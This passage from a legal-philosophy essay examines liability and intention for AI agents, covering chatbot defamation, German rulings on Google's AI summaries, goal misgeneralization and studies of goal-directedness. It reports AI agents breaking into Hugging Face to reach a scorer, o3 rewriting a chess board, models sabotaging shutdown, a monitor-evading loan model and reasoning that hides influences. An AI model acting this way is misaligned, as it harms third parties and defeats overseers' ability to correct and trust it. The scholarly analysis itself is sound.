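Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it lists offences that never happened, with dates. If the man is a public figure, he would have to prove actual malice, and Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model had any. If he is a private person, proof of negligence may be enough. Even then, they compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate before they publish, whereas a language model predicts text in response to a request.

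Under this approach, the man's claim depends on what the designers did. They should have chosen the training material with reasonable care, tested the model, installed filters for harmful output and kept them up to date. They should also have warned users about the risk of false statements, although a warning would not excuse careless design. Different companies may build a model, adapt it and offer it to the public, and each company's duty depends on its role.

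The person who typed the request has intentions, so Ayres and Balkin largely apply ordinary defamation law to anyone who publishes the answer. Someone who prompts a model for damaging material about a public figure, without caring whether it is true, acts with actual malice. Other users should take reasonable steps to check the model's output before passing it on. That duty could become lighter if models rarely produce false information.

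### Machines as liability shields

In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave a different reason for keeping responsibility with people. The European Parliament had just asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Bryson and her co-authors accepted that legislators could do this, but warned that people would then use robots for legally risky activities and leave the robots liable for the results.

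Their example is the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of states created to try to control the world tin market. The Council ran up debts that it could not pay when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords found no rule that made the states liable, because the contracts were with the Council. Courts occasionally hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but they have no precedents to follow for a new kind of legal person. A robot could run out of money as the Council did, and the threat of prison would not deter it.

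Compulsory insurance might cover damages that a machine has no money to pay, but it would not make the owners more careful unless their premiums reflected the risk. Companies may also try to avoid liability by blaming a machine, even without any change in the law. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website.

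### Why an AI agent is not quite an employee

Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their inaccuracies, and a company whose employee signs contracts in its name has to honour them. If companies could avoid these obligations by using AI, they would have a reason besides cost to replace their staff.

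The comparison is useful to victims because an employer can be liable without being at fault. If a receptionist carelessly gives away a patient's appointment and the patient's illness gets worse, the clinic pays for her negligence even if it chose and trained her well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It ordinarily requires a wrong by the employee, so the clinic is not vicariously liable if the receptionist took proper care. An AI agent owes no legal duties and cannot commit a tort, so a clinic that uses one could argue that it is never vicariously liable for what the agent does.

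A court could respond by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human employee had done it, much as Ohm proposed rewriting the reports on OpenAI's agents. Where the tort requires intention, the court could use Ayres and Balkin's presumption to supply it. This would mean assessing the machine's conduct after all, but only to decide what the company owes.

Riedl and Desai (2025) also note in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent can be personally liable for exceeding their authority. Suppose someone authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document, and the agent spends $150. If the overspending was outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. The risk of such liability, or of criminal penalties, gives human agents a reason to stay within their instructions, but software faces neither.

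It may also be unclear whom the software is working for. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item for $450 and $425 and chooses the higher price because the company running the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty to the shopper. An employee usually has one employer, but an AI agent may have a developer, a deployer and a user with conflicting interests, and the employer analogy does not determine which of them should pay.

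### Google's AI summaries in the German courts

A German court avoided these problems by treating a machine's words as the company's own. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google over the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Two publishing companies had complained about the summaries shown when someone searched for a business name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One summary began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summaries also linked the publishers to businesses they had no connection with. The first source cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

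German law holds the operator of an ordinary search engine only indirectly responsible for what the search finds, so the operator has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible for its AI summaries because they had their own wording and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links, but the judges compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. They also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages for statements those owners had never made.

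The judges at LG München I had to balance the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression. They gave that freedom less weight because an algorithm produced the summaries, which did not express anyone's conviction and were mainly part of Google's business. Their reasoning is close to Ayres and Balkin's argument about liberty, although the judges did not rule out some protection for Google's speech.

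The judgment does not settle what to do when a law requires intention, because the publishers wanted an injunction (an order to stop), which German law grants without proof of fault. To get damages, they would ordinarily have had to prove intention or negligence. The ruling may also be overturned. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal.

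Four days later LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a very different view of the same kind of summary. A perfume distributor had complained that the AI named cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that users recognise the summaries as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to create its own content. They also found that Google does not steer what the summaries contain, because that depends on what others have published.

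The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the distributor had to show that Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The facts also differed, since the Munich summaries made a false connection, while the Berlin ones summarised comparisons that other websites had actually made. The two rulings are therefore compatible, but the judges clearly disagreed about how far a company controls what its AI writes. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, nevertheless sees German courts converging on direct liability, and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm made under different laws. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

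### Careful companies and uncompensated victims

A standard of reasonable care leaves some victims without compensation. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a year about named people. After extensive testing and filtering, one answer in a million falsely accuses someone of a crime, so there are 100 victims a year. If each suffers $20,000 of harm, the total is $2 million. Another filter would halve the errors, preventing $1 million of harm, but it would cost $5 million. A reasonable company could leave it out, and the victims would bear the whole $2 million.

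Errors of this kind already happen. A Google summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and uses the number of Google searches to estimate that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, and most mistakes do no harm. But even a low rate of serious errors could affect many people.

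Ayres and Balkin can reply that strict liability is also an objective standard, and would make the company pay all 100 victims. But they would apply it only where the law already applies it to people, and for defamation they choose negligence. In copyright, they would excuse AI companies that take reasonable steps to prevent infringement, such as filtering out text that copies the training data, so a careful company would again owe nothing. They compare this to a 2023 Senate bill on securities law, which combined strict liability with a defence for anyone who took reasonable steps.

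Their rule against lighter duties provides a better reply. A clinic pays for its receptionist's negligence even if the clinic itself was careful. If it replaces her with an AI agent and then pays only for its own carelessness, it gains the kind of advantage the rule forbids. To prevent this, courts would have to make the clinic pay whenever the agent's conduct fell below an acceptable standard, whether they took that standard from a competent receptionist or from a well-made machine. Some victims would still get nothing, as already happens when a receptionist makes a reasonable mistake.

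### Convicting people for carelessness

In criminal law, judging people by whether they acted reasonably, rather than by what they intended, may be as unjust as attributing a machine's intention to them. Suppose a clinic manager carelessly gives an AI agent too much access, and the agent breaks into another clinic's calendar. Under a reasonableness standard, she would be guilty of hacking because of a lapse in judgment. If a human assistant had broken in without her knowledge, she would ordinarily have committed no crime.

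The argument about liberty does not justify this difference. A program may not need the protection of a subjective test, but the manager could go to prison. If people are always the real parties in interest, their liberty is at stake, and some would avoid useful software if an unexpected result could make them criminals.

American courts limit presumptions about what a human defendant intended. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors might have thought the prosecution did not have to prove intention. A presumption about what a program intended would raise a similar concern if prosecutors relied on it to convict the manager.

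Supporters of the fourth position can answer that reasonableness should decide civil liability, while serious crimes should keep their ordinary mental requirements. Ayres and Balkin's examples, defamation and copyright infringement, mainly concern civil claims. The clinic would then compensate the other clinic, but the manager would be guilty of hacking only if she had the state of mind that the statute requires. Legislators could also create a lesser offence of deploying an AI system carelessly, much as many countries punish careless driving less severely than deliberate killing. OpenAI could then owe a great deal of money for the Hugging Face break-in without anyone being guilty of hacking.

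## Whether a machine's objective amounts to an intention

Even a court that judges only people may need to know a machine's objective. A clinic that keeps using a scheduling agent after learning that it cancels other people's bookings to free slots is taking a known risk, while a clinic whose agent once deleted a booking through a software fault may have done nothing wrong. The difference depends on the agent's objective, and people use "objective" to mean at least four things.

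### Four meanings of "objective"

- **What the designer wanted.** The company that built the scheduling agent wants users to get appointments without harm to other patients.
- **What training rewarded.** During training, a program scores the agent's attempts. If it counts only confirmed appointments, cancelling a stranger's booking costs the agent nothing.
- **What the system learned to pursue.** This could be confirmed appointments, but it could also be empty slots, or a confirmation message on the screen.
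- **What the user asked for.** Today's user wants an appointment for tomorrow.

Only a learned objective, or a request that the system has adopted and plans around, could function as an intention within the system. The designer's wishes belong to the designer, and the reward is usually a number that the system stops receiving when training ends.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that a system can learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and picks up a coin. They wanted the agent to fetch the coin and rewarded it only for doing so, but in every training level the coin was at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. Researchers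 call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not want.

During training, running to the end of the level earned the same reward as running to the coin, so the reward could not determine which of the two the agent would learn. Agents went for the coin far more often when a small share of the training levels had it at a random location.

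The CoinRun case undermines the first step of the fixed-objective argument, that developers and users set a machine's final objective. The developers set the agent's reward, but the agent learned to run to the right, an objective nobody had chosen. A developer's records of what it rewarded are therefore weak evidence of what a system is trying to do. The case doesn't show that the agent chose its objective or could reconsider it.

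The CoinRun agent may not even have had a goal. It may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may only have learned to move right. A mirror-image level, with the start on the right, would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent trying to reach the end would run left.

### Scoring a system against a possible goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea about prediction into a measure. They call a system goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better than chance by supposing it pursues a particular goal. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and a piece of cheese that may be on either side.

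1. Draw a causal model of where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Suppose that the mouse's utility depends only on getting the cheese.
3. Work out how such a mouse would behave at every level of competence, assuming that its choices are otherwise as random as possible.
4. Find the level that best predicts what the mouse really does, and compare those predictions with a coin toss.

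For a single decision with *n* options, the score is:

average of log *p*(the choice made) − log(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the probability that the best-fitting model gives to the mouse's choice. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, so the average of log *p* is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A coin toss gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally strong evidence that the cheese matters to it.

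MacDermott and colleagues tried the method on simple agents crossing a grid beside a cliff. The score fell as they made an agent's choices more random. The score for reaching the goal area also fell when they made that area larger, much as hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aim than hitting a small one.

They also prove that if a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate result, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the goal. For example, an agent that can get the user an appointment only by freeing a slot scores at least as high for the free slot as for the appointment. This fits the law, which counts the means to a goal as intended.

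Side effects are as much of a problem here as they were for Dennett. On full days, a wish to upset strangers predicts the scheduling agent's cancellations just as well as a wish for a free slot, so the observer also has to watch the agent on days with free slots. Throughout its training, the CoinRun agent would likewise have scored as equally directed at the coin and at the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which situations the observer sees and which variables he or she thinks to include. They add that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative, because any program with predictable output counts as fully directed at that output.

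In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that eats the cheese might have wanted that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the observer has to decide which of these to test. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

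Choosing a description is less of a problem in court than in a laboratory, because a statute specifies the forbidden result and the prosecutor has to prove only that one. The problem of several agents is harder to avoid. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and each one's actions depended partly on messages from the others.

### Tests of language models

A clumsy mouse may want the cheese and keep missing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

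goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with an unreliable ruler. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and that its towers average 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. Most of the models scored below 1. They measured carefully when they only had to find a block's height, but took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat.

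These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are outdated. A low score also would not prove that a system lacked an intention in the legal sense, since a burglar who searches half-heartedly still intends to steal.

Persistence is closer to what Bratman meant by commitment. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed language models managing a simulated investment fund to maximise profit, while news items and stakeholder messages pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers scored drift from 0, with all the money in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that served the rival goal. Arike and colleagues had found a tendency to drift in every agent they evaluated with an earlier version of this test (*Technical Report*, 2025). In the 2026 version, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing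 profit for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations.

The results were worse when the models took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and several carried on in the same direction. In a related test, some models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently across the tests. When the researchers changed the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit in its standard mode, but switched to low emissions when it reasoned at length before acting.

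These results count against the idea that a machine has one fixed objective, because what a model pursues can depend on its instructions, how long it reasons and what another model did before it. They count less against the claim that it has intentions. A new employee who continues a dishonest practice that a predecessor began may still intend it. In criminal law, intention depends on what a person was aiming at when they acted, and a court could apply the same test to an agent whose goals shift.

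Behaviour alone does not show whether a system represents its goal internally. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B moved across grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. It may have learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having, in which case this learned tendency was competing with the goal given in the prompt.

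The researchers then trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, along with several of the model's planned moves. The model's actions broadly matched this information. The evidence would be stronger if altering the internal map made the model change course, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

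An agent also needs something like a belief to intend anything, since it cannot cancel a booking to free a slot unless it expects that cancelling will free it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers, used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts, and found that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs". If this holds up, a court could estimate how likely an agent thought a side effect was, which is what Ashton's formula for oblique intent requires.

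### A score for functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would give a system between 0 and 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** its behaviour centres on a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates consequences.
- **Volition:** it starts actions that nobody prompted.
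- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together as means to an end.

The average places a system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would get closer supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imagined assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, the second-highest level. They would require a lawyer to approve the contracts' key clauses. Developers could lower a system's score by giving it less memory or letting it plan fewer steps ahead.

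Nobody has yet validated the test, and Chiappetta and Mahari warn that systems might behave differently when evaluators are watching. Because the test weights its scores equally, a system with 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level without aiming at anything. Equal weighting may be acceptable for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but not for deciding whether it meant to cause a particular harm.

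### Gervais and Nay's two experiments

Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents show the kinds of behavior that courts treat as evidence of intention in people. In the first experiment, they told an agent to build a small web service with a login check. While it worked, they introduced failures: software it needed was missing, it lacked permission to use certain files, another program occupied its network connection, or its settings were corrupted. They ran 50 trials, randomly varying the order and severity of the failures.

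The agent did not switch to a different goal in any of the 50 trials. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and usually tried something else, such as writing the service in another programming language. When it gave up, it acknowledged the obstacle and did not substitute an easier task. Sometimes it had already written complete code that could not run because of the faults. It finished the job most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay suggest that small fixes were then useless, so the agent had to rethink its whole approach.

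In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence with each other. One had to keep costs down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the rounds allowed. The agents proposed terms that their instructions did not mention and bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits.

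The absence of goal drift is good but limited evidence against accident. With 50 independent trials and no drift, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More importantly, a missing file blocks the model's goal but gives it no reason to pursue a different one. When Menon and colleagues gave their models a rival goal, or a history of pursuing one, several drifted from their original one. Gervais and Nay do not say which model they tested or how often it finished the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering.

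Nay also runs Norm Ai, a company that sells legal infrastructure for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how the law treats them. Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* describes scores that experts gave successive Anthropic models for behaviour such as autonomy and persistence. The average rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Newer models look more purposeful to these experts, but the scores don't show why the models behave that way.

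The bluffing is harder to interpret than the persistence. An agent may claim to have a budget limit because it expects the claim to lower the price, or because people often say such things in written negotiations. Gervais and Nay could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that the other side has already seen its real budget. An agent that bluffs to lower the price should then stop bluffing.

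### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, when she first saw a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could talk, recorded Nim's sessions and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim also seemed to produce signs for food or tickling more or less at random until somebody gave him what he wanted.

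In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same mistakes in research on AI "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that developers do not want. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They don't deny that scheming may happen, but they argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describe the results in language that assumes the models have human motives.

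In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. In another study, models answered certain questions wrongly after researchers told them to, as a model that follows instructions would. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

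Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control for studies in which a model has to complete a task and allow its own shutdown. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and tell it that another dessert is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as much as it does over shutdown, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence that it wishes to survive.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face break-in. It harmed a real company, researchers did not write a story to tempt the agents into it, and Wijk and colleagues counted how many agents took part. The break-in was large and well documented, but it could still have more than one explanation.

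### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause of an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Ohm compared the records of the Hugging Face attack to a confession, but the records are useful in that way only if what the agents wrote helped cause their actions.

A model's explanation of its reasoning sometimes leaves out an important influence on its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added a hint about the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Models often switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Some researchers took this omission as an attempt to deceive, but it need not be one. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often such an omission would happen by chance.

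Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The answers often changed on some tasks and hardly ever did on others, so the written steps mattered much more for some tasks than for others.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record. If developers penalise a model for writing about forbidden behaviour, it may learn to continue the behaviour without writing about it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) mentions at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against models' written reasoning. These affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much the training had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

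Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, still think written reasoning is a sound source of evidence about the models of that time, which were much less capable without it. They expect it to become less dependable as models learn to do more without writing. A long attack on another company's computers probably depends more on written plans than a multiple-choice answer does. If an agent writes that it will cancel a stranger's booking to free a slot, and then does so, the note is good evidence that it intended to cancel the booking. If it writes nothing about the stranger, that is weak evidence that it did not foresee the stranger's loss.

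### Telling an intention from its rivals

Experimenters can test the other explanations by changing one circumstance at a time and running the agent again. The table shows how this might work with the scheduling agent.

| Rival explanation | What to change | Result that favours an intention to free the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Make the first attempt to cancel fail | The agent tries another way of freeing the slot |
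| Reflex | Tell the agent that cancelled slots now go to a waiting list | It stops cancelling bookings |
| Role-play | Give it convincing evidence that the bookings are real | It cancels anyway |
| Instruction-following | Remove any suggestion of cancelling from the prompt | It thinks of cancelling by itself |

Reflexes can look much like plans. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it is probably not trying to influence what the owner thinks. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs only when an opponent might be fooled.

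Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been planning to evade the monitor, or it could have picked up a habit of harsh wording with no idea of its effect.

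Researchers studying role-play gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scene in which a guard hides a security breach from the president. The model described the guard's posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. But when they told it that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think this prompt had really changed what the model believed about itself.

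Role-play matters in law mainly because it affects what the agent knows. An actor who fires a real gun, believing it to be a stage prop, intends to pull the trigger but not to kill. An agent that mistook a real calendar for a simulation might intend to cancel an entry without knowing that anybody would lose an appointment. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that telling a model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. This counts against role-play as the explanation for the attacks, if the model believed what it was told.

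Evidence that a machine was following instructions counts against the claim that it was scheming more than against the claim that it acted intentionally. A receptionist who cancels a booking because her manager told her to still cancels it intentionally. If an AI agent does the same, the instruction is evidence that the manager intended the cancellation too. Unclear instructions can also make a model seem to have a goal of its own. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes one model's shutdown resistance to confusion about priorities, because the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, at rates that varied with the model and the wording.

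METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the task and giving the agents the scorer's code at the start. If they then left Hugging Face alone, they probably broke in originally to get the code. On the functional view, they would have intended the break-in as a means of getting it. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to investigate which "motives" lay behind their most serious incidents and how training produced them.

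If a developer has kept the same version of a model, along with the prompts and the records of what it did, investigators can put the model back in the same situation a hundred times to see what it does, which is impossible with a human defendant. The main difficulty is that the model may recognise the replay as a test. When Smith and colleagues asked Google's models about prompts from a widely used honesty test, the newer and larger models generally judged most of the prompts unconvincing. A replay would be useful to a court only if the model treated it as seriously as the original task.

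## Whether a machine can be negligent or only defective

If the scheduling agent overwrites a stranger's booking because it never checked the calendar, a court does not have to determine what the agent intended. A human assistant who did the same would be negligent, but it is less clear whether the agent can be. Negligence law judges conduct by an external standard, which anything capable of acting might fail to meet. However, people who blame someone for failing to meet it usually assume that the person could have done better. The alternative is to call the agent defective, like a kettle with a faulty switch. The choice affects who pays for the lost appointment, what the stranger has to prove and which losses can be compensated.

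### A test of conduct

Menlove lost even though his lawyers said that he had done his best with the haystack. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, explained in 1881 why courts reject this defence. Some people are born "hasty and awkward" and are always having accidents. Heaven may make allowances for them, Holmes wrote, but their slips are "no less troublesome" to their neighbours than guilty neglect would be. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, applies the same reasoning to machines, arguing that a computer's conduct is what injures people, whatever the computer may have been "thinking".

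If that is right, a court may need only the agent's log, which shows that the agent wrote to the calendar without reading it first. Finding out what the agent was aiming at could take many reruns under altered conditions.

However, Holmes was explaining when people must pay their neighbours, and he assumed that the defendant owed them some care. Menlove's haystack was dangerous too, but nobody called it negligent. Courts also don't apply the outward test to everyone. The 1934 *Restatement of Torts*, which Rane quotes, makes exceptions for children and the insane. Courts generally compare a child with other children of the same age, so they take some account of a defendant's abilities.

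### Whether the machine could have taken care

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made capacity central to blame for carelessness. J. W. C. Turner had argued that an inattentive person's mind is blank, and that nobody can help having a blank mind. Hart replied in 1961 with the example of a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets the 10.15 train. The signalman has normal memory and intelligence, so he could have thought about the train. He is blamed for not thinking about it, so he cannot also use that as his excuse.

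Hart concluded that a criminal court should ask both whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether the accused could have taken them, given his own mental and physical capacities. Without the second question, Hart thought, courts would convict some people who could not have done better, which is a kind of strict liability. Civil courts mostly accept holding such people liable. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, notes that tort theorists call the objective standard a "pocket of strict liability" for people who cannot meet it.

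Hart's test gives different results for different scheduling agents. An agent without permission to read the calendar could not have checked it, and is no more careless than a signalman whom nobody told about the 10.15 train. But if an agent can read the calendar and does so in 97 out of 100 runs of the same task, then in the other three it had the ability to check and did not use it, which is close to what people mean by a lapse. The block-measuring models that Everitt and colleagues tested lapsed in a similar way.

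But Hart's "could have" requires more than usually working. A car that starts on 97 mornings out of 100 is not negligent on the other three. The signalman could have made an effort, for example by keeping an eye on the clock, and the prospect of blame gave him a reason to make it. Defenders of the view that machines have no will can say that the agent could not have made an effort. Defenders of the functional view might look for a process inside the agent that adjusts how much it checks to how much is at stake. If the agent checks more often when a prompt mentions surgery, it is less like the car.

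Some philosophers think that even the signalman is not to blame. In 2009 the American criminal-law theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan denied that anyone is culpable for a risk they did not notice. They imagine a couple who are busy with a dinner party and forget that they have left their small child in the bath, where the child drowns. Once the parents had forgotten, nothing they were aware of gave them a reason to go back, and people cannot decide to remember something they have forgotten. If they realised on leaving the bathroom that they might forget, they consciously took a risk, which is recklessness rather than negligence. On this view neither a machine nor a person can be blamed for inattention, though courts could still use negligence to decide who pays for the harm.

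George Sher replied to this kind of scepticism, also in 2009, with the case of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school absorbs her for hours and she forgets the dog. In Sher's view, she had all the information she needed and failed to use it because of her own concerns and habits of attention. He holds people responsible for a lapse when it falls below a standard that applies to them and comes from the attitudes and dispositions that make them who they are.

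Sher's account fits ordinary practice better, since people do blame the forgetful and the forgetful blame themselves. It also seems to allow for careless machines, because an agent's failure to read the calendar surely comes from dispositions it acquired in training. But Sher is describing the dispositions of a person who can recognise reasons and act on them, and whether a machine has a self of that kind is the same dispute that arose over the will. Jurors may readily call an agent careless, but finding that it deserved blame for carelessness would need more support than finding that it had an aim. Plans and repeated attempts are evidence of an aim, whereas a record with a step missing looks the same whether or not the agent could have taken that step.

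### The cost of looking first

A court that only has to decide who pays can avoid most of this by using the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss without it. Judge Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Suppose reading the calendar before writing to it costs 5 cents in computing and delay, and that without this check the agent overwrites one booking in 1,000, with each overwrite costing somebody $200.

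- Burden of the check: $0.05
- Expected loss without it: 0.001 × $200 = $0.20

The check is worth making if it works reasonably well. If it caught only one clash in five, it would cost 5 cents per booking and save 4 cents.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent knew or wanted, so anyone can apply it to a receptionist, a language model or a web form. For the same reason, it can show that a precaution was missing without showing that anything was careless. An engineer could use it to show that a river needs a higher bank, but that would not make the river negligent.

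The same calculation applies to the developer who left the check out. If the agent makes 10 million bookings a year, omitting the check saves $500,000 and costs other people $2 million. The developer would also struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen an overwrite, since a trial of 3,000 bookings has a 95% chance of producing at least one. Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis, describes a negligence regime for AI as one that examines how carefully the creators designed, tested, deployed and maintained their systems. Ayres and Balkin would apply their objective standards to people like the developer, who can owe a duty of care.

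A developer may be liable even if the particular accident was unforeseeable, because courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Rane gives the example of *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which an employee was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of a machine with its fur soaked in gasoline, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the burning rat was not. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article first published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers of autonomous agents should not escape liability just because the chain of events was new or obscure.

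An entirely unexpected kind of harm is a harder case. Selbst discusses Ryan Calo's imaginary hybrid car, which has the goal of saving fuel and learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the family. Selbst considered this unrealistic in 2020, because AI systems then had a single purpose and could usually fail only at that. His reasoning is now dated, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be solving practice problems. But a developer who knows that an agent can do many different things may find it harder to call any of them unforeseeable.

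### What to compare a machine with

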